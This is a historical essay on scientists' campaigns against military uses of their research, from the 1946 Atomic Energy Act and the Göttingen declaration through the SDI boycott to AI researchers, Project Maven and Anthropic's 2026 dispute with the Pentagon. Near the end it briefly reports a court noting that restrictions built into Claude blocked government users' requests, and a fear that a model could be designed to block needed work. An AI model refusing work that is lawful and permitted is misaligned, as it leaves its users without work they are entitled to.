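In October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. The US Army had helped draft it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable despite some misgivings. Many of their colleagues objected, both in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. They wanted to discuss their research freely now that the war was over, and they thought the bill would keep the military in charge of it.

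They took their case to Congress and the newspapers. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* described a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" and reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. That autumn the scientists founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which had some 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that they ran their campaign from a Washington office with one secretary and found allies in civic groups and trade unions.

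Several legislators disliked the bill too, and Truman withdrew his support. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon offered a substitute that would transfer atomic energy to a civilian commission, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge. General Groves objected to the substitute's weak security provisions, to the small role it gave the military and to civilian custody of atomic weapons. Congress passed it anyway, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

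By then Congress had changed the bill in ways the scientists disliked. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb) that McMahon's first version represented their views, with its emphasis on research and openness, but that late changes added heavy punishments, including the death penalty, for passing on nuclear secrets. The final *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) put all civilian uses second to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". A military officer had to head the commission's division for military applications. A committee of Army and Navy representatives could object to any decision that affected the armed forces and, if the secretary of war or the navy supported the objection, take it to the president.

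The new Atomic Energy Commission supplied radioactive materials for medicine and research, as the scientists had hoped. It also built bombs, and the US stockpile grew from about nine in 1946 to more than a thousand by 1953. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how it expanded its factories, opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore and developed the hydrogen bomb. Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, was already furious with the commission by the spring of 1948. He complained to its chairman that it was afraid of upsetting ultraconservatives in Congress and the armed forces. Truman left nearly all the weapons in the commission's civilian custody, but from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military took over almost the whole stockpile.

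In the history dissertation *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, Bridger (2011) writes that the Manhattan Project scientists who became politically active wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it, share information about it with the Allies, and put nuclear energy under international civilian control. She credits them with some success only on civilian control, which went to an American agency rather than an international one. On sharing information, they ended up worse off than before. The act that created the agency cut off Britain, which had sent its own physicists to work on the bomb, and in 1947 the British government decided to build its own.

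The scientists still deserve much of the credit for civilian control. Wellerstein says that the argument that defeated the May–Johnson bill, that it gave the military too much power, was one their movement particularly pushed. *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists*, a University of Washington thesis, describes them as having become a respectable political lobby. They also had their own interest in the outcome. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that they distrusted the military and worried about limits on research. Without them, Congress would probably still have set up some kind of commission, but military officers could have sat on it. The scientists had much more effect on who ran the nuclear programme than on what it produced.

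### The Göttingen declaration

In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who wanted tactical nuclear weapons for his new army, called them little more than a development of artillery. A week later, on 12 April, eighteen of the country's leading nuclear scientists published a reply from Göttingen. They included Max Born, Werner Heisenberg, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann.

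The Göttingen Eighteen explained that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They thought a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by giving up all nuclear weapons, and they declared that none of them would help make, test or use any. They did not ask the great powers to disarm, and they conceded that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, though they didn't trust it to do so forever. In the same statement, they urged the country to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy by every possible means and offered to keep working on those uses.

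Adenauer answered that this was a matter of foreign and military policy and had nothing to do with scientific knowledge. Five days later he met some of the signers, and his government then announced that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask for their help. It had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make any on its own territory. Adenauer wanted access to American weapons, which did not require the help of German physicists.

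Nobody had therefore asked the Eighteen to do the work they refused. Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in that September's election, and in March 1958 parliament voted to give the army modern weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, which would stay under American control. West German ministers also held secret talks with France and Italy about jointly producing nuclear weapons, until Charles de Gaulle came to power in France and ended the talks. The declaration did help start a public argument. Trade unions, churches and the opposition Social Democrats campaigned against nuclear arms in 1958, and a year later several of the Eighteen founded the Federation of German Scientists to keep working on such questions.

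West Germany never built a bomb, but that doesn't show that the Göttingen declaration worked. The country had other reasons not to build one, including its 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons, American protection and the certain hostility of its neighbours. By refusing to work on nuclear weapons, the eighteen scientists who signed the declaration may still have made a bomb harder to build if a later government had wanted one, because replacing most of the country's senior nuclear scientists could have taken years.

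### Atoms for Peace and the Indian bomb

The declaration rejected the bomb and embraced nuclear power, but it is hard for a country to develop nuclear power without coming closer to having a bomb. Many people in the 1950s hoped the two could be kept separate. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers share materials and knowledge for electricity, medicine and farming. Under this policy, known as Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign scientists and helped other countries get reactors.

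A reactor that runs on natural uranium turns some of it into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the used fuel. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor of this type, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed to keep its chain reaction going. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors had the right to check.

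On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. Its government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a kind that engineers might one day use for mining or digging canals, and said it had kept its word. The claim was not absurd, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both studied such uses, but the same device could also destroy a city. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter rules.

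A promise of peaceful use therefore meant little unless it defined "peaceful" and somebody checked that it was kept. West Germany built a large nuclear power industry under international inspection and did not acquire a bomb, so the Eighteen's two demands were compatible in their own country. Even there, civilian work helped to spread weapons. Some of the centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took from Urenco, a company that enriched uranium for power stations, were German.

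India might have got its plutonium without foreign help, though later, because its atomic energy programme had capable leaders who wanted to keep the option of a bomb open. But scientists who promoted reactors abroad as an alternative to weapons still had reason to ask for inspections first. Franck's committee had warned in 1945 that inspections would be needed.

### Pugwash and the test ban

Three months after the Göttingen declaration, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a Canadian village. The meetings became regular. Participants came as individuals, so they could discuss ideas their governments had not approved, and some then advised those governments. The Federation of German Scientists became West Germany's Pugwash group.

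Supporters often credit Pugwash with preparing the way for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Bridger gives more weight to scientists who worked inside the American government. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower brought leading physicists into the White House as advisers, and several pressed him for a test ban. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, became President Kennedy's science adviser and played a key role in getting the treaty ratified. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also sympathised with the advisers. The American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to sign, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them and fallout had alarmed the public.

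The treaty stopped most of the fallout but not the arms race. The United States carried out more tests underground after 1963 than it had in all the years before.

Pugwash may have had more influence in Moscow. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that international networks of scientists influenced both the Soviet dictatorship and American officials, many of whom regarded the scientists as amateurs. *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of his book on the subject, calls the argument powerful. *The paradox of state strength* (2009) credits such a network with "considerable success" in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. It argues that the opening of the Soviet system after 1989 let the scientists promote their ideas more freely but made them less effective. In a closed system, a few people who could reach the leader might change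 a policy, but that access mattered less once many groups could compete for attention.

### Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency because his laboratory was running well without him. The agency asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about the subject, so he persuaded his boss to let him study chemical and biological weapons instead. He told this story at 94 in an interview with Statecraft, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*.

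Meselson had a security clearance and visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. An officer showed him a building about seven storeys high with fake windows, where the Army made anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why, the officer said that biological weapons would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson realised that this was the best argument against them. The United States was one of the few countries that could afford a large nuclear arsenal, and it would lose that advantage if anyone could buy a weapon that killed as many people for far less money.

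Even someone who cared only about American power could accept this argument. In public, Meselson also made others. In *Preventing CBW*, a pair of essays from the 1960s by Meselson and John Humphrey on how to stop chemical and biological warfare, Meselson warned that nobody could predict the effects of a biological attack. An attack meant to kill might kill hardly anyone, while one meant only to make people ill could cause mass deaths. Germs might also become more contagious as they spread through people and animals, so even testing them in the open air could endanger the whole human species. Humphrey thought it illogical to single these weapons out as especially cruel, since napalm was hardly better. He stressed the practical point that no country had yet invested so much in them that it would feel unsafe without them.

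For several years Meselson wrote papers inside the government with little effect. The agency's director referred the subject to the White House, which was too busy and sent it back. Then the West German defence minister asked for authority to use American chemical weapons stored in his country, and cabinet members suddenly had to think about the issue. Meselson also worked outside the government. In 1967 he helped to organise a petition to President Johnson about chemical and biological weapons, and some 5,000 scientists signed it.

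Meselson's best connection was Henry Kissinger, whose Harvard office was next door to his laboratory. They complained to each other about their divorces and travelled together in Meselson's car at a Pugwash meeting in Europe. After Richard Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a secret session and cultivated the young assistants who wrote senators' speeches.

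On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons and the first use of lethal chemical weapons. He had yet to decide on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep them all. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to keep only those made by chemists, and the State Department wanted to give them all up. Kissinger recommended Laird's position in his paper for Nixon. Meselson had written Kissinger a memo, mostly about technical matters such as the weight of artillery shells, but he also quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how the president could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism". Nixon gave up all toxins in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section of the memo on the president's credibility had mattered.

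The main evidence for Meselson's success is his own recollection of conversations from more than fifty years earlier. He says in the interview that Reagan had just proposed an anti-missile system when Meselson briefed the senators, but it was Nixon who had. Some documents support his account, including Kissinger's copy of the toxin memo, which an assistant had marked up. Meselson probably did influence the toxin decision, in which the president had little at stake and was choosing between three boxes on a form.

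Nixon had other reasons to give up biological weapons as a whole. In 1968 nerve gas from an Army test site had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah, and Congress was asking questions. Protesters were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, so the president would benefit from good news about arms control. Laird had asked for a review of the policy. The armed forces also had little need for biological weapons because they had thousands of nuclear ones. Meselson's achievement was to have a convincing argument and a well-placed friend when the government finally wanted to decide.

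As a result, the United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1971 Nixon turned part of Fort Detrick over to cancer research. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty, which became the Biological Weapons Convention, and countries began signing it in April 1972. The convention bans the development, production and possession of biological and toxin weapons but does not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research, employed thousands of scientists to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson found that explanation plausible in the 1980s, but in 1992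 he led a team to the city that studied where the victims had been and showed that the spores had drifted downwind from the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the same year that the military was responsible.

Humphrey pointed out in the 1960s that a biological weapons factory could be small and look like any plant that made antibiotics or vaccines. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States pulled out of the talks in 2001. Meselson blames the drug companies' trade association, which assumed that its members would object to inspectors. He says the head of Merck told him afterwards that the company would have welcomed them.

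The American renunciation of biological weapons removed one large arsenal and gave other countries a reason not to start building their own. It did not persuade the Soviet leadership to do the same. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying too. But if the United States had kept its weapons, the Soviet Union would have had an even better reason to build its own, and more governments would have learned how cheap such weapons were.

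### The pledge against missile defence

In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a proposed shield against nuclear missiles. The programme began recruiting university scientists in the spring of 1985, and thousands inquired about contracts. Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois responded by asking colleagues to refuse the contracts.

Their pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous". Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Like Thurston two years later, they did not want to lend the programme their universities' prestige. John Kogut, one of the organisers at Illinois, told The Christian Science Monitor that he expected the pledge to slow the programme's growth, which would give Congress time to reconsider and drop it (*Scientists lining up for and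 against Reagan's 'star wars'*, 1986).

The pledge to refuse funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars") spread fast. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, a New Zealand newspaper report archived in Papers Past, stated that 42 out of 56 in physics and 25 out of 42 in mathematics had signed at Princeton. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) counted more than 40 campuses that October. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In October the organisers claimed nearly 7,000 signatures and nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 top-ranked physics departments.

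Computer scientists also objected, because software would have to control the whole shield and work the first time anyone used it in battle. Some of them issued a statement from the UC Berkeley CS Division (1985). A few experts resigned from posts connected with the programme. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories, who might have had to leave their jobs if they refused the work, instead wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,000 had signed it by October 1986.

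Many people who signed the campus pledge took other military money. They objected only to SDI, so the pledge was probably easier to sign than a promise like Kuipers's. Some also gave up very little by signing, because physicists who studied galaxies or subatomic particles were unlikely to get an SDI contract. A majority of a department could therefore sign without the programme losing much.

The boycott did not leave the programme short of researchers. At Cornell, where the pledge had begun, the director of the electrical engineering department estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of its faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one engineer there, who used the money for research on growing semiconductor crystals, did not see SDI as being about shooting down missiles. Bridger says that thousands of scientists and engineers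 took contracts while many others protested. Most of the work went to weapons laboratories and aerospace companies, where the pledge had little reach. An SDI official pointed out that very little of the research was basic research.

Congress slowed SDI's growth. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, come from Physics Today's *SDI* (1987), and include money for the Department of Energy. The second column shows what officials had planned to spend on missile defence before Reagan announced SDI.

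| US fiscal year | Earlier plan | Requested for SDI | Appropriated | Cut from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 1986 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 22% |
| 1987 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 35% |

Over these three years the administration asked for about $5 billion more than the earlier plan, and Congress granted about $1.9 billion of the increase. That was a serious setback for Reagan. But spending still more than doubled between 1985 and 1987, which suggests that the boycott did not succeed.

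The timing is also evidence against giving the pledge much of the credit. Congress made the 1985 cut before anyone had signed. The largest cut came after the pledge had spread, but Congress was then also trying to reduce a huge budget deficit. According to a magazine clipping in the Reagan Library, the Senate voted 57 to 38 in 1985 against a proposal to cut more than $1 billion from the programme, and the head of SDI was fighting resistance inside the Pentagon as well as in Congress. Officers had their own weapons to pay for, which made them allies of the physicists even though they would never have signed a petition.

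Public opinion hardly moved. In January 1985, 62% of Americans in a CBS News/New York Times poll thought such a system could work and 23% thought it could not. In November, after six months of publicity about the pledge, the figures were 58% and 27%, a change small enough that chance could explain part of it.

Technical criticism probably did more than the refusals. An American Physical Society panel on laser and particle-beam weapons reported in 1987 that too little was known to judge whether such weapons could ever work in a missile shield, according to The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. Scribner wrote the same year, in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, that such studies had made many members of Congress less willing to pay what the administration wanted. Defenders of SDI suspected the critics of bias. *The scientists' opposition to SDI* argues that many scientists already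 believed in arms control based on mutual vulnerability, in which neither side can protect its cities, and that this influenced their technical doubts. That may be true of some, but Bridger notes that in 1987 a study from Livermore, which was working on the shield, also found its technology very vulnerable.

Petitions can exaggerate agreement, because people who disagree don't sign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group opposed to SDI, therefore paid a polling company to interview 549 physicists chosen at random. The physicists opposed deploying the shield by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Most therefore shared the organisers' opposition to the weapon, but not their objection to all research on it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina was deeply worried about the programme's goals but still warned against pressuring colleagues who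 took its money.

The pledge made universities more careful about lending their names. The president of MIT publicly rejected attempts to present research there as support for SDI. The president of Caltech complained when the Pentagon implied that his institute was a major SDI centre, when it had only one engineer with a six-month contract. If the programme's managers wanted to impress Congress with the names of famous universities, these complaints made that harder.

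Soviet scientists may have had more influence on how SDI affected the arms race. They told their leaders that the shield would be difficult and expensive to build, and that cheap countermeasures such as decoys could probably defeat it. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* quotes Mikhail Gorbachev asking his advisers in March 1986 whether they should stop being so afraid of it. He worried about it for some time afterward, but in 1987 he agreed to a treaty on medium-range missiles without first getting limits on SDI.

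The United States had spent about $30 billion on the programme by 1993, according to two of its former directors in an article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the technology was still far from ready. Reagan's shield was never built, which pleased the physicists, but in 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile shield with interceptors in space.

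### Insiders, outsiders and military allies

George Kistiakowsky's career shows the risk of working from the inside, even though that approach seemed to work for Meselson. Kistiakowsky had been Eisenhower's science adviser. Although he opposed the Vietnam War, he helped design an "electronic barrier" of sensors, which he hoped would let the United States stop bombing and end the war sooner. He believed that McNamara had assured him of this. But he lost control of the technology, which the military used to keep fighting, and he resigned quietly. Meselson also had access to powerful people, but he was trying to get rid of something, so he didn't give the military a tool it could turn to another purpose.

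Scientists who advise the government usually have to keep their disagreements private to remain advisers. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised several presidents, did not. In 1968 he and Hans Bethe published an article explaining how cheap decoys could defeat an anti-missile system that the Johnson administration had proposed, and he then lobbied senators against it. When Nixon proposed his own version, all four former presidential science advisers testified against it. In 1973 Nixon abolished the committee through which scientists had advised the White House, partly because of Garwin. An adviser who dissents publicly may win the argument but leave no scientists in a position to argue against later policies from inside the government.

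In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop Nixon's missile-defence system, and the vice-president's vote defeated the amendment. The Army went on to build one site in North Dakota. Bridger thinks the scientists' technical arguments swayed Congress against the system and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences, which gives them slightly too much credit. Still, their campaign came within one vote of stopping a major weapon, and so had far more effect than most petitions do. It relied on people who knew the secret details and could explain in public why the system would fail.

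Scientists outside government can speak freely, but they need some way to make it listen. In 1946, atomic scientists had the prestige of having built the bomb, a bill already before Congress and a public that knew almost nothing about atomic energy. The Göttingen Eighteen were famous enough for the chancellor to receive them. Most scientists have no such advantages, which is one reason the organisers of the missile defence campaign collected thousands of signatures.

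Refusal worked mainly by attracting attention. Adenauer did not need the Göttingen Eighteen's help, and SDI found other contractors. But newspapers are more likely to report that most of a physics department has refused money than that most of it has doubts about laser weapons, so refusing gave the signers' arguments a wider audience, though the signers still had to persuade someone with a vote.

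It helped campaigns even more if the armed forces did not badly want the weapon. Nixon could give up biological weapons because his generals had better ones, and Laird supported him. McNamara supported the test ban, which still let the weapons laboratories test underground. Official access was not enough to stop the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build it. The 1946 act had created their committee, so they had the access that other campaigners wanted. But the Joint Chiefs wanted the weapon, the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

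Civilian control is a partial exception, because the scientists won against Groves, the Army's most prominent nuclear officer. He lost control of the laboratories, but the armed forces kept getting bombs and eventually got custody of them. None of these campaigns took away a weapon that military leaders considered essential.

Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed. If scientists started 100 campaigns and 5 succeeded, and historians wrote books about those 5 and 5 of the most dramatic failures, a reader of all ten books would think that half of such campaigns succeed, rather than one in twenty. Nobody has a full list of the petitions that officials filed unread, as Stimson's assistant did with Szilard's, or of the memos that never reached anyone like Kissinger. Campaigners who won also had more reason to tell their stories, and interviewers had more reason to ask.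 Successes can be missing too, since an official who drops a bad idea after talking to a physicist may leave no record of it.

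## AI researchers and military use, 2015 to 2026

The physicists who refused SDI contracts mostly worked at universities, where each could decide which grants to apply for. Companies now build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, so most leading AI researchers work for companies. The Pentagon still funds AI research, including through DARPA grants for alignment, but more often it buys a product that a company has already made. These products usually come with a usage policy listing what the buyer agrees not to do with them. A researcher at the company can't turn down the contract herself, but she can press her employer to refuse it or insist on limits, and she can resign.

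### The open letters and the KAIST boycott

In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, organised it. Thousands of researchers eventually signed, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

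The signers argued that weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves would be feasible within years, and that if one major power developed them, others would follow. Unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons would need no rare materials, so factories could produce them cheaply, and terrorists and dictators would eventually get them. The signers called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and wanted a ban before the arms race began. They also feared that such weapons would turn the public against AI in general.

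The signers shared Forge's worry about cheap designs that outlast the wars they were made for, but they applied it to one class of weapon and did not address other military uses of AI. They were also asking governments to act, so signing committed them to nothing. The institute's 2018 pledge committed its signers not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 5,000 people signed, including Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist. DeepMind signed as an organisation.

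In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for AI and national defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh in Australia, announced a boycott of KAIST. They said they would not visit the university, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He did so almost at once, and they called off the boycott within a week.

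The boycott threat was serious because a research university depends on its foreign colleagues, but KAIST gave up very little. Its president said it had never intended to build such weapons. The centre stayed open, and its announced projects included navigation for large unmanned submarines. The boycotters got a public promise they could quote later, but they had no way to check whether KAIST was keeping it.

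### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied software and help. After its staff found out, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter in April 2018 telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in "the business of war". Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. About a dozen employees resigned.

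In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Pichai then published AI principles in which Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cyber security, training, and search and rescue. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and because it lacked some of the required certifications.

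The Maven protest is the clearest success for AI researchers in these years, because a large company gave up military work that it already had and wanted to keep. But other companies took over Maven, and the data company Palantir now runs a later version of it. The pledge was also less strict than it sounded, since a program that finds vehicles in a video arguably doesn't have injury as its principal purpose.

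On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. He later told an interviewer that the world had become much more dangerous and that Google's principles had not changed, because the company had always weighed benefits against harms. But the 2018 list had ruled out some uses whatever their benefits. The promise Google's staff had won was easier to withdraw than a limit in a contract, because the company didn't need anyone else's agreement.

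### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, an American company that makes the AI model Claude, has supplied US intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's policy let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

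In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth told the company's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

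Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. But he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for national defence, and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

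Amodei asked for much less than the researchers who signed the 2015 letter. They wanted to ban autonomous weapons, while he wanted to delay their use until they worked and had proper oversight. His limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon's formal letter of 4 March was narrower, applying only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon had a replacement, since the country was at war. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked message to his staff, in which he had accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about their agreement.

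Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, and found them illegal on 27 August. The law in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a military system. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The day after the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a threat, a Pentagon official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

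The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges held the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to block work the military needed.

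These rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on the law. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model after delivering it. But Anthropic trains every new version, so a customer has to trust the company or test each one itself for unwanted restrictions. The Pentagon runs such tests, and Lin saw no explanation of why they would not be enough.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment if they refuse a Pentagon demand. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic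 PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open that month.

The Pentagon did not wait for the courts to rule. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September it was preparing to move all its classified work to other models by October. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The change took longer than planned because Claude was part of so many systems, including Palantir's version of Maven. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing it had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Sankar sells software to the Pentagon, so he had a strong reason to reassure it. Still, the military replaced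 one of the best AI models in the world in about seven months, during a war, so Anthropic was nearly as replaceable as George.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Whether Anthropic's refusal kept AI out of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance depends on what its competitors agreed to. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company said its contract protected the same two limits, but some analysts thought the wording left wide loopholes.

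Google signed an agreement for classified work in late April. According to press reports, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Both sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

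A promise of lawful use rules out only what the law forbids. If officials may legally buy an American's location records, they may also legally have an AI model analyse them. American law does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the policy. Google's clause therefore adds little to the rules the Pentagon already sets for itself, whereas Anthropic's limits would have applied even to lawful uses.

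After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon also made sure that the next company to refuse would be easier to replace. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said that it would never again rely on a single AI supplier, and announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. This works against campaigners' hope that each refusal will make the next one harder to get around.

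### A campaign inside Google DeepMind

A DeepMind research scientist spent the first months of 2026 trying to get limits into Google's contract, and has since published a long account of the effort. He says he began because Google sold cloud services to the federal department whose immigration officers had shot and killed at least two people in January. He shifted his focus to military work when the Pentagon started pressing AI companies to drop their restrictions.

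The Maven protesters had relied on large numbers of employees. He thought Google had since learned to deal with petitions and could easily replace 100 ordinary engineers, but not a few star researchers. He therefore concentrated on Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge and helps lead Google's main AI project. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal without limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dean and other Google and OpenAI employees also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In March *The New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because of this brief and partly because Google had abandoned Maven in 2018. The Maven protests still affected Google's reputation eight years later, but they did not prevent the deal.

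The scientist also wrote a 25-page proposal. It would require a human to control each attack and a neutral auditor to check that control. It would bar the use of Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation, but would allow missile defence and logistics. If the government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memos explaining why a use was lawful. A board of seven senior employees would advise on contracts, and Google's AI staff would learn in a yearly report if executives had overruled it.

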